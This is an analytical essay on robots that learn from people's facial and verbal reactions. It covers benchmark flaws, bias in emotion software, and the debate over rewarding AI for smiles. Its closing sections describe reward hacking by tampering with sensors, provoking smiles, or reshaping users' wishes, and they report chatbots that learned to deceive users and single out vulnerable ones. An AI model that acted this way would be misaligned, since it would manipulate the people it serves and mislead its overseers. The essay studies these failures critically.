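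Reaction times can't be far below zero, so a standard deviation twice the average usually means that a few very long delays pull the average up. For example, if nine people react after 7 seconds and one after 125, the average is 18.8 seconds and the standard deviation is about 37. The typical reaction in the hallway may therefore have been much faster than the average.

Late reactions are still a problem for learning. TAMER and similar methods divide feedback among the actions of the last few seconds, but one person in the hallway commented on an error only when the robot served plain hot water. The error had occurred several steps earlier, so a system that attributed the comment to the most recent action would have penalized the delivery.

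An uncorrected error can also lead to a series of reactions. In one interaction, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, made the movements to insert it anyway, closed the machine and brewed water. The first response was "Oh no". Later, someone explained that the machine was unlikely to make coffee without a capsule. Of the 22 errors that the robot didn't correct immediately, 14 led to further reactions, which became more explicit in nine cases. A robot that misses the first reaction may therefore get a clearer signal later, but it may have already served water without coffee by then.

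### Do people get used to errors?

Seven people used the coffee robot more than once. Five of them stopped filming it on later visits, and three paid less attention, for example by looking at their phones or walking away while it worked. These numbers are small, but they fit the decline in facial expressiveness that Candon and colleagues found during repeated games with a robot.

In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues saw people's reactions weaken within a single session. They asked 42 people to tell a "trainee robot", played by a human actor in mirrored sunglasses, which basket to put clothes in. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor after the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Others showed no immediate reaction to errors and calmly repeated the instruction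 in more detail.

Reactions can also become stronger. Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, studied 26 people whose robot failed three times in a row during a conversation. Participants first showed confusion, then pursed their lips and spoke impatiently. One reason for the difference may be that watching an arm misplace a sock takes little effort, whereas a conversation can't continue if the robot keeps failing to understand.

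Liu and colleagues trained models on individual participants, and these detected errors in the same person's reactions with an average accuracy of 93.5%. The test was very favourable to the models. The researchers shuffled the video frames before dividing them, so almost identical frames could end up in both the training and the test data. They also labelled every frame after the first error as an error, so a model could succeed by detecting that someone had shifted in their chair since the start. Accuracy fell to 74% when they trained the models on reactions to the first error and tested them on reactions to later ones. A robot that learns how its owner reacts to a first mistake may misread reactions to later mistakes.

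Some people stop reacting to the robot. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), children whose robot repeatedly failed to understand them took longer to respond after each error, and increasingly turned to the researcher or left the room. In six of the 13 coffee interactions with more than one error, people lost interest, and in nine they physically helped the robot, so both happened in at least two. Because repeated errors can increase or reduce feedback, a robot can't judge how serious an error is from the strength of the reaction alone.

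Three of the seven repeat visitors also reacted when the robot did not repeat an error they had seen before. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. The 2022 alarm would probably misclassify such reactions, because the face changes at the same point where the robot previously made a mistake.

### Phones and other people

People filmed the robot in 44% of interactions and used their phones for other things in 38%. A raised phone can hide the face from the robot's camera, and a smile may be a reaction to a message rather than to the robot. People mostly stopped filming once they had seen the robot before, but ordinary phone use is unlikely to disappear.

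The presence of other people produced more information about the errors, but also more distraction. Every member of a group reacted to the errors, while some people who came alone did not. Groups volunteered information about 22 of the 23 errors they saw (95.65%), compared with 3 of 20 (15%) for people alone. They did this by describing what had gone wrong or suggesting a cause, for example that the machine hadn't pressed hard enough to pierce the capsule.

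A robot would need speech recognition to use this information, because it comes from what people said. It is still implicit feedback, because people were mostly talking to each other. They spoke to their group after 51% of errors and to the robot after only 14%. If someone explains the problem to a friend, the robot can learn from that explanation.

The robot would have to pick out such explanations from everything else people say. Groups said 2.81 informative sentences a minute, 14 times as many as people on their own. But they also said 4.18 sentences a minute unrelated to the robot or its task, about 42 times as many. A smile could be a response to the robot, to a friend's joke about the robot or to a different conversation. The owner of a household robot will often be alone with it, and in those cases the 15% figure is more relevant.

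### What context would help?

The most accessible context is what the robot itself is doing. Suppose a coffee robot fails at one in 20 attempts to insert a capsule, and people grimace after 20% of failures and 1% of successes. If someone grimaces just after an attempt, the probability of an error is

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 51%

While the coffee is brewing and the arm isn't moving, an error might begin in only one of 1,000 moments. The same calculation then gives a 2% probability. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a robot shouldn't interpret a grimace the same way at every stage of its work. If a sensor also indicated that the gripper was empty, the probability would rise again.

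Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze and an analysis of the whole scene to work out what caused a reaction. A grimace is more likely to be about the robot if the person is looking at the coffee machine rather than a phone. In a group, a shared reaction could be stronger evidence than one person's smile, though the group may be laughing at a joke. The robot would also need a record of earlier visits to recognise relief that a previous error hasn't happened again.

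Even with this context, people may disagree with the designers about what an error is. Some visitors treated the robot's tight grip on the cup as a mistake, although the researchers had designed it to keep the robot from dropping the cup. Bremers and colleagues define an error as an action that doesn't go as intended and leave the final judgement to the people affected. By that definition, the visitors' reactions were useful feedback about the design, but a robot that responded by loosening its grip would spill more coffee.

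General-purpose vision-language models could supply some of the context without special training. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, using recordings of a mobile rubbish bin in a university café. They studied whether people wanted to use the bin, not whether it had made an error. Simple software looked for someone glancing at the bin, or for the bin coming within 1.2 metres of someone who hadn't glanced at it. A larger model was used only when one of these happened. It analysed a few seconds of video and chose whether the bin should approach, leave or wait for more evidence. This reduced requests to the larger model from 487 to 129.

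One of the experts who had labelled the original recordings judged that, for clips that began with a glance, the model described people's behaviour correctly in 60% of cases and chose a suitable action in up to 74%. Waiting when the evidence is unclear makes sense because people repeat and exaggerate their signals if the robot doesn't respond. But waiting works less well for errors, where it could lead to another cup of hot water.

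A coffee robot could instead stop and ask whether something is wrong. Janssens and colleagues likewise recommend that robots ask for feedback where they need it. This would replace an uncertain implicit signal with an explicit answer, but it would interrupt the visit. At the 2022 system's false-alarm rates, the robot would ask one to three unnecessary questions during an average visit.

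## How much a stranger's face reveals: the bystander reaction benchmark

A coffee robot in a hallway mostly serves people it has never met, so its reaction mapping would need to work on strangers. ERR@HRI, a yearly competition for software that detects robots' errors from people's behaviour, tests this ability. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes the third edition, which had two main tracks. In one, the software had to tell from a webcam recording whether someone was watching a failure or an uneventful video. In the other, it had to tell whether the person expected things to end badly. Nobody in the test recordings appeared in the training data.

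### Is this person watching a failure?

The recordings for the first track come from *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (Bremers, Parreira and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 109 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants watched up to 46 short videos while their webcams filmed them. Forty of the videos showed a person or robot failing at something, and six control videos showed a task going well. The researchers kept the recordings of 54 participants and excluded the others, who had watched too few videos or whose recordings had problems such as poor lighting.

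The viewers had nothing at stake, unlike the people in the taxi game, who lost money when the taxi crashed. Viewers' reactions to the same video varied widely. Some laughed at a mistake that worried others, some saw a failure coming and reacted before it happened, and some never reacted.

The 2026 challenge used 1,645 recordings of 45 people and reserved nine people for the test. Of those nine people's 326 recordings, 283 showed someone watching a failure. A program that labels every recording "failure" is right 86.8% of the time. Its F1 is 0.93 for failures (2 × 0.868 × 1 ÷ (0.868 + 1)) and 0 for controls, so its macro F1, the average of the two, is only 0.46.

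The organisers' baseline, a small neural network that works directly on the video images, had a macro F1 of 0.502. Its separate F1 scores were 0.892 for failures and 0.113 for controls, from which one can work out how many recordings it got right:

| | Failures recognised, of 283 | Controls recognised, of 43 | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "failure" | 283 | 0 | 86.8% | 0.46 |
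| Baseline | 259 | 4 | 80.7% | 0.50 |

The baseline labeled 28 recordings "control" and was right about four of them, or 14%. If it had picked the 28 at random, it would have been right 13% of the time. So it beat the constant answer on macro F1 by occasionally guessing "control" rather than by using information from the faces.

Its first correct answer came after 8.8% of a failure recording on average, or about 1.4 seconds. This may not mean it detects failures quickly, because the whole recording counts as "failure", including the part before anything goes wrong, and a program that always answers "failure" would be even faster.

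Nine teams registered for the challenge and three submitted valid models. Each of the three beat the baseline in at least one track, but the organisers' paper omits their scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the models did much better than chance. Even a good score would need careful interpretation, because the models were tested on new people watching the same videos as in training. A model could succeed by learning how people look, perhaps slightly bored, while watching six particular control videos.

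### Expecting a bad ending

A warning before a failure would help a robot more than an alarm after it. For the second track, the organisers used the Bad Idea dataset, which Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bad Idea, Right?* Parreira's team showed 29 people 30 videos that stopped just before the outcome, such as someone on a rope swinging towards a tree branch. The viewers predicted whether the situation would end "well" or "poorly". According to ERR@HRI's *dataset info*, the label records this prediction, not the real outcome. If a viewer wrongly expects a cyclist to fall, the software should still answer "poorly".

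Viewers' faces were more active when they expected a bad ending. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of 17 action units, including the one that raises the lip corners in a smile. However, the test treated about 77,000 video frames from only 29 people as separate observations, so even trivial differences could have been significant.

Predicting the answers of new people was much harder. The best of the original models was right 54.5% of the time, while always answering "well" would have been right for about 53% of the frames. When the researchers removed the 15 people who showed no visible reaction, the best model reached 60.2%. This suggests that blank faces are a large part of the problem, but a robot would still have to work with people like these, who made up about half of the group.

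The labels are also imperfect. In pilot tests, some people reasoned about the video instead of trusting their first impression. Someone might see a person about to jump off a high building, expect it to end badly, and still answer that it would end "well" because somebody had chosen to publish the video.

In the 2026 challenge, the baseline for this track had an AUC of 0.564 on six new people. With 180 recordings, the standard error is about 0.04 even assuming the recordings are independent, so the result could be due to chance.

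### The 2024 and 2025 editions

The earlier editions used conversations with real machines instead of videos. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which 23 employees talked to a robot well-being coach at their workplace over four weeks. The software had to use measurements of their faces, voices and posture to detect the robot's mistakes, moments when the person seemed uncomfortable, and "ruptures", meaning either of the two.

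| Task | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Baseline macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mistakes | 71% | 83% | 0.54 |
| Awkwardness | 73% | 77% | 0.57 |
| Ruptures | 68% | 66% | 0.42 |

The third column follows from how much of the test time each problem took up. Ten teams registered and three submitted results.

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. This time the software also received the transcribed words. The baseline caught 39.54% of the machine's errors and raised 163 false alarms. Given its F1 of 0.24, that works out to 34 of 86 errors caught, so only 17% of its alarms were correct. Judging by the average session length, it raised a false alarm slightly less than once a minute. Two teams beat the baseline.

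The baselines are deliberately simple, to give entrants room to improve on them, so they show how hard the task is for a standard method, not what the best method could do. The task is hard partly because of the labels. Cao and colleagues note that people didn't react to every error, yet the software loses points for missing an error even when nobody's behaviour changed. *REPAIR-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for failed robot responses, has the same problem because it counts every moment after the end of a failed response as a reaction to failure, whether or not the person's face changes.

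### A camera below the chin

A model tailored to one person should do better with that person than a model built for strangers. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds. It also tried a neckband with two infrared cameras that film the chin and cheeks from below, so the wearer can move around without facing a camera.

Thirty people watched 20 videos of failures and 10 control videos, and the researchers kept the data from 25 of them. One neural network converted the neckband's images into values for 52 facial movements, such as opening the jaw, and three head angles. A second network used the changes in these values over time to detect whether the wearer was reacting to an error. An ordinary camera filmed the same people for comparison.

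| Source of the facial data | Accuracy on unseen people | Accuracy after training on 5% of one person's data |
|---|---|---|
| Neckband | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary video, analysed with OpenFace | 60.6% | 78.8% |
| None (always answering "no error") | 57.8% | about 58% |

For strangers, the neckband was 8 percentage points better than always giving the same answer, and ordinary video was 3 points better. Even these margins are generous, because the researchers chose among models and training lengths by their accuracy on the test data, and the people in the test weren't complete strangers to the system. Each had spent about five minutes copying facial movements in front of a phone, and the network that reconstructs faces had trained on those recordings.

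The neckband's advantage disappeared with personal models trained on 45% of each person's data, where ordinary video did about 1 point better. If the results for the personal models are sound, training on a person's own data seems to matter more than the choice of camera.

### Random moments from the same videos

The personal figures are probably too high because the researchers selected the training data at random from the same recordings they used for testing. Each person contributed about five minutes of usable data, so 5% of it is roughly 15 seconds. If they drew single frames, those 15 seconds were scattered across nearly all the videos, and half of the test frames were within about 0.6 seconds of a training frame.

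A person's face hardly changes in 0.6 seconds. Suppose a woman watches one of the control videos with her chin on her hand. The model learns from a single training frame of her that this posture means "no error", and it can then correctly classify the other frames of her watching that video without learning anything about how she reacts to errors.

Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions*, show how large this effect can be. They trained the same kind of image network twice on each of two datasets, one of which apparently came from the same laboratory participants as the neckband study. The main change was how they divided the data, though they also used a different training algorithm each time:

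| Where people watched the videos | Accuracy, frames divided at random | Accuracy, people kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 99.5% | 48.1% |
| In the laboratory | 99.1% | 54.7% |

Always answering "no failure" would have been right 58% of the time, so the near-perfect models had learned nothing useful for new people. They also failed in new surroundings. One model's accuracy fell from 99.5% on the home recordings to 44.2% on the laboratory ones.

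The original BAD experiments show a similar drop. When the same people appeared in training and testing, F1 was 90% to 95%, depending on how the researchers labelled the frames. Two of the three labelling methods did no better than chance on people the model hadn't seen, and the third averaged 63.65%, but this test covered only four people. Liu and colleagues, who also shuffled their frames, acknowledge not testing their models on unseen people.

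In these comparisons, a model tested on people it was trained on can do better both because it has seen nearly identical frames and because it has learned how those people react. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a personal model on someone's reactions to 15 of the videos and testing it on the other 15. Until someone does this with the neckband data, 84.7% is best read as an upper estimate.

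### How many reactions would a robot need?

Taking both neckband figures at face value shows what the gap would mean in practice. Suppose a robot collects several reactions to the same behaviour and goes with the majority. With three reactions, the majority is right if all three readings are right or exactly two are. At 65.8% accuracy, the probability of this is

0.658³ + 3 × 0.658² × 0.342 = 0.73

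The same calculation for larger numbers, assuming that the readings are independent and equally accurate for errors and non-errors, gives:

| Number of reactions | Majority is right, at 65.8% each | Majority is right, at 84.7% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 97.2% |
| 25 | 94.9% | over 99.9% |

A robot needs about 25 reactions from strangers to reach 95% confidence, but only about five from someone whose face it has learned. A household robot that hadn't learned its owner's face would have to repeat the action about 25 times.

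Repetition also helps less than the table suggests, because errors in reading the same person aren't independent. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time for 60% of people, but only 37% of the time for the other 40%, who tend to laugh at failures and frown when they concentrate. Its average accuracy is 65.8%. After 25 reactions from one person, the majority reading is almost certainly right for someone in the larger group, but right only 9% of the time for someone in the smaller group. The average is then about 64%, slightly worse than with a single reaction. Reading 25 different people avoids this problem, unless they're in the same room and laughing along with each other.

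### What do faces express?

Whether more data and better networks could fix this depends partly on how reliably faces show emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the evidence and found the link between emotion and expression too weak to infer someone's emotion from facial movements alone, although many engineers have assumed that each emotion has a characteristic expression. People scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. On this view, the low scores of ERR@HRI's baselines are unsurprising, since a failure shows in a face only if it causes an emotion and the person expresses it.

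The psychologist Alan Fridlund argues that faces are tools for influencing other people, so a smile invites someone to join in or stay friendly, whatever the smiler feels. In *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (1991), he had people watch a pleasant video alone, with a friend, or alone while believing that a friend was watching elsewhere. They smiled more when they had a companion, even an imagined one, although they didn't report being happier. This fits what happened in the hallway, where every member of a group reacted to the coffee robot's errors but some people on their own didn't. It also suggests that the viewers in the BAD dataset, who sat alone at their computers, had little reason to show a reaction.

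People can smile even when they are frustrated, though software usually treats a smile as a sign of pleasure. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (2012), Hoque and colleagues asked people to act out frustration and later frustrated them for real. People smiled in 10% of the acted cases and 90% of the real ones. Human judges did worse than chance at identifying the frustrated smiles, but a program that tracked how each smile developed over time could tell frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy.

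The main evidence that facial expressions vary regularly with the situation comes from Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*. They used software to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries and relate 16 kinds of expression to situations such as weddings and sporting events. About 70% of the pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. The software had learned from labels given by English speakers in India, so it may have applied one culture's categories to everyone. Still, such consistency is hard to explain if faces have no regular relationship with what is happening.

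The two sides disagree more about emotion than about engineering. An association can be reliable across six million videos and still be nearly useless for interpreting one person's face in a two-second window. Fridlund's theory also predicts smiles at weddings, because there are many people there to smile at. A robot can use winces as feedback whether they express distress or warn others, as long as they follow errors more often than they follow anything else. But it can't assume that this ratio is the same for everyone.

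### Whose faces does the software misread?

Culture affects how people interpret faces. In *Facial Expressions of Emotion Are Not Culturally Universal* (2012), Jack and colleagues showed randomly generated facial movements to Western and East Asian observers and asked which emotion they saw. The Westerners associated each of six emotions with a distinct set of movements, while the East Asians' sets overlapped more and conveyed intensity through the eyes. If one group labels the training videos, the software learns that group's interpretation.

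Commercial software has also treated people differently by race. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran two products on photographs of professional basketball players. One rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled just as much. A robot that used such a score as its error signal would wrongly register annoyance from Black users more often than from white users.

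Some people's faces are harder for software to measure. Taati and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, found that software located facial landmarks less accurately in older adults with dementia than in healthy adults of similar age. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, and paralysis can prevent it on one side of the face. A reaction mapping may then classify an upset person as calm and content. This is a serious weakness in a care robot, because its users are more likely than most people to have these conditions.

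*Facial Expression Production in Autism* (2018), a review by Trevisan and colleagues, found that autistic people show facial expressions less often and for shorter periods than non-autistic people, and are less likely to mirror someone else's expression. But it found no difference in intensity, so a model trained on non-autistic people might miss reactions that are clearly visible.

ERR@HRI's published scores don't show whether any of these groups fare worse. With nine people in one test and six in the other, nobody could measure this reliably. Bremers and colleagues warn that their participants are skewed by age, ethnicity and location. The average age was 28, and many lived in South Africa, Portugal, Poland, Mexico or Italy.

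### The cost of calibrating to each user

Calibrating a model to each user could correct some of these errors, because someone who always laughs at failures is easy to read once the model has been trained on their reactions. Parreira and colleagues suggest a calibration round for anticipatory reactions too. The neckband study used only 15 seconds of training data, but that figure leaves out most of the work. Participants first copied facial movements for five minutes, then watched about seven minutes of video, and the researchers used another 20% of each person's data to check the model during training. The researchers also had to exclude five of the 30 participants, two because their large earrings interfered with the images.

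Calibration also requires a record of when each error happened. Videos make this easy, but how someone reacts to a stranger's robot falling over may not predict how they react when their own robot breaks a cup. The robot could make errors on purpose, as the coffee robot did, or ask its owner to press a button whenever something goes wrong. The button gives the best labels, but it is the explicit feedback that the camera was supposed to replace. One round of calibration may not be enough, because people's reactions fade or change as they get used to a robot.

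Calibration helps least for people whose faces show nothing, such as the 15 in the Bad Idea dataset who had no visible reactions. A personal model for them would have to use other signals, such as their voice or whether they reach out to help.

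## Rewarding machines for human smiles: Hibbard's proposal and its critics

Even if software could read every face correctly, a machine rewarded for smiles would still have a reason to produce smiles whether or not people liked what it was doing. Writers on AI safety have argued about this problem since 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that very powerful machines should value human happiness and recognise it from people's reactions.

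### The proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He didn't think laws could control them, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would find the loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for humans.

Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more complex machines as a fixed source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would value those predictions too. The taxi game also used a reaction mapping as a reward, but these machines would be in contact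 with billions of people.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against maximising average happiness. If nine people rate their happiness at 8 and a tenth at 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. He took as his model a mother who values each of her children and helps where help is needed.

### Mannequins and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected to the proposal on a mailing list in 2003. He wrote that a happiness drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard replied in May 2003 that an intelligent machine would learn what happiness depends on, such as family, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and would associate drug addiction with unhappiness. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with milk and warmth and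 grows into something much richer.

But a machine can know what makes people happy without being rewarded for making them happy. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates this with contraception, which people use even though they understand that sex evolved for reproduction.

In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In an email of 5 June 2006, he added that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human.

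Yudkowsky answered in an email of 12 June 2006 that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way people want. Any program can tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a drawing of a smiley. Whether it counts both as smiles depends on what it learned from its examples, and the examples are consistent with either answer.

Labelled examples can fit many different ways of sorting images into "smile" and "not a smile". There are 2⁴ = 16 black-and-white images of four pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into these two groups. If people label ten of the images, there are still 2⁶ = 64 ways to sort the remaining six. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images of 256 by 256 pixels.

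Hibbard was right that engineers could fix this particular mistake, for instance by including smileys among the negative examples, but they can do this only for mistakes they think of. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, used an optimiser to search for images that image-recognition networks would classify confidently. Although the networks were accurate on ordinary photographs, the optimiser found patterns that people could not recognise but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

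The most important objection in *Magical Categories* applies even if the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. Yudkowsky argues that such a machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. While the machine was weak, it would seem to work well, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He wrote that a machine with the goal "make us smile" might paralyse people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, and that one with the goal "make us happy" might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The smiles in the first case are on real human faces, so a better recogniser would count them too.

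### What Hibbard conceded

By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser in his proposal with one that keeps learning. In the passage he quoted to Yudkowsky, one set of processes learns what happiness looks like, guided by whether people agree with its judgements, and another set learns to produce that happiness. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because a machine could manufacture agreement as easily as smiles, and he imagined it making tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

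Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, finally accepted that his idea was flawed, though for a different reason. He thought the machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face claim and called it moot. Soares cites this note as an admission that the machine would build cheap animatronic figures that mimic happiness, but Hibbard never conceded that.

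### The argument, premise by premise

Behind the mannequins and electrodes is a short argument:

1. The machine's reward is the reaction that people express.
2. People can express the reaction without the approval that it normally indicates.
3. A capable optimiser finds the cheapest way to produce the reaction.
4. The cheapest way does not require approval.

If all four premises are true, the machine will get smiles from people who don't approve of what it does. The critics tend to leave the fourth unstated, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

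Hibbard's design doesn't quite fit the first premise, because his machine would also value people's health and wealth. But the machine would have to measure those too, so the same problem arises. Alex Turner raises a more serious challenge in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and doesn't necessarily create a machine that wants reward. A robot vacuum that received smiles for clean floors might just develop a habit of cleaning. Reward couldn't have taught it to use electrodes if it never tried them during training.

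Turner's argument works best for policies that learn by trial and error, because a lot depends on which ways of getting a smile they happen to discover. It is weaker for a machine that predicts how many smiles each plan would produce and picks the plan with the most, which is closer to what Hibbard described.

The second premise has been well established since the nineteenth century. Smithsonian Magazine describes a photograph of the neurologist Duchenne making a patient grin by touching his face with electrical calipers. Bostrom's scenario does the same to more people. Smiles can mislead even without equipment, since people smiled at the coffee robot in the hallway both when it worked and when it failed. Hibbard wanted to combine faces with voices and body language, which are harder to fake all at once, but a drug could change all three.

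For the third premise, Soares cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. The algorithm found a solution the researchers hadn't considered. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines.

Soares also argues that strange solutions should be expected in general, because an optimiser tends to push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme. Suppose the goal is to maximise the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, and the machine has 70 tonnes of material. It could support 1,000 people who weigh 70 kilograms each, or build 70 million figures that weigh a gram each. Size and moral worth aren't part of the goal, so the figures score 70,000 times higher. A rule that only real humans count would exclude the figures, but the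 machine could still use drugs to make people look happy, or electrodes if drugs were banned.

Agar thinks this kind of reasoning exaggerates the danger. His example is IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but couldn't have planned a trip to Christchurch. He expects machines to gain the ability to act in the world gradually, which gives people time to correct those that behave badly. AI agents can now plan and book that trip, so part of the gradual change he expected has happened.

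Yudkowsky would presumably reply that gradual progress gives no warning if weak machines earn their smiles by doing their jobs well. The fourth premise matters here because doing the job well may stop being the easiest way to earn a smile quite early. Suppose a robot vacuum needs 40 minutes to clean a floor well enough to earn a smile, but only ten seconds to play a funny sound that earns the same smile. A machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to discover that, and its owner would probably notice if it played the sound instead of cleaning.

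### Three routes to an undeserved smile

A machine can collect unearned smiles in three ways, and each needs a different defence:

| Route | What the vacuum might do | Does the owner smile? | Does the owner approve? | Would asking her the next day reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the sensor | Feed its camera an old recording of her smiling | No | No | Yes |
| Provoking the reaction directly | Play a funny sound after missing half the floor | Yes | No | Probably |
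| Changing what the person wants | Persuade her that dusty floors are healthier | Yes | Yes, by her new standard | No |

Hibbard offers a partial answer to tampering in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). He defines the machine's goal in terms of its best estimate of the world, which it calculates from its actions and observations. If the machine replaced its own camera feed, its estimate would take into account that the feed no longer carried information about the owner. The estimate would become less certain, so the machine would act less successfully on her behalf. The argument fails in a fully predictable world, where the machine could learn everything once and then stop observing.

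Secure cameras don't help with the other two routes, because the smile is real. The third is the hardest to judge, because education, advertising and friendship change what people want all the time, and people are often glad of it afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a machine for influencing those preferences. They compared eight ways of defining the machine's goal when preferences can change, and all eight either allowed some undesirable influence or made the machine too cautious.

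### A choice between two actions

Suppose a service robot can do one of two things for 100 people:

| | People satisfied | People who smile |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 80 | 50 |
| Action B | 40 | 90 |

A robot that earns one point per smile chooses B because it earns 90 points instead of 50, even though 40 fewer people end up satisfied. The robot needs only enough experience to learn which action gets more smiles, so this can happen without any tampering.

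Adding some direct information about satisfaction helps only if it counts for enough. If the share of satisfied people has weight *w* and the share of smiling people has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are

A: 0.8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.3*w*

B: 0.4*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.5*w*

The two are equal at *w* = 0.5, so the robot prefers A only when satisfaction counts for more than half of the reward.

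A smile is also less likely to indicate satisfaction after B than after A. After A, at least 30 of the 50 people who smile must be satisfied, since only 20 people are dissatisfied. After B, at most 40 of the 90 people who smile can be satisfied. Researchers who had watched only A would reasonably conclude that a smile is good evidence of satisfaction, but this would stop being true once the robot switched to B.

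### Systems that learned from smiles

Researchers have built several systems that learn from smiles or similar reactions, though all are far weaker than the machines Hibbard had in mind.

In *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues recorded the facial expressions of a small group of people as they viewed simple sketches drawn by a program. They then trained the program to produce sketches that it predicted would get more positive expressions. In later evaluations, the new sketches got significantly more positive expressions. People also rated them more highly, so in this case the extra smiles went along with people liking the drawings more.

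In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018), a robot entertainer told different types of jokes and adapted to its listener's sense of humour, using only smiles and audible laughter as feedback. The researchers compared it with a version that didn't learn, in a study with 24 people. Comedy is an unusually safe use of this reward because making people smile and laugh is close to the goal. If the robot finds an easier way to make people laugh, it has become better at comedy, unless the jokes are cruel.

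The tutoring robot that worked with 34 preschool children is a harder case, since its real purpose was to teach them words in a second language. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, rewarded it for a combination of engagement and valence, meaning how positive a child's expression was. The children learned new words over the two months, and valence increased significantly among those whose robot adapted to them, compared with those whose robot didn't. The reported advantage of adaptation is therefore in the children's mood, which was part of the reward, and a happier child hasn't necessarily learned more.

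*Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) trained a network on people's spontaneous smiles and used its predictions, rather than live reactions, to reward an agent for exploring a simulated environment. The agent covered more ground, collided less often and kept going for longer than agents trained with other methods. The images it collected also helped other vision systems learn faster. Because nobody was watching, the agent had no one to manipulate, but it could in principle have sought out scenes where the network wrongly predicted a smile.

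The four studies report no manipulation, but none tested for it. The systems had little opportunity to manipulate people, because they could only draw, pick a type of joke, choose among motivational strategies or move around a simulation. A proper test would give a system a choice like the one between A and B, reward it for smiles, and measure satisfaction separately. The sketch experiment came closest, because it collected ratings as well as expressions.

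### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots have more freedom, since they can say anything. The evidence about them comes from explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up, so it applies to smiles only by analogy.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to get positive feedback from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In one setting, a booking chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

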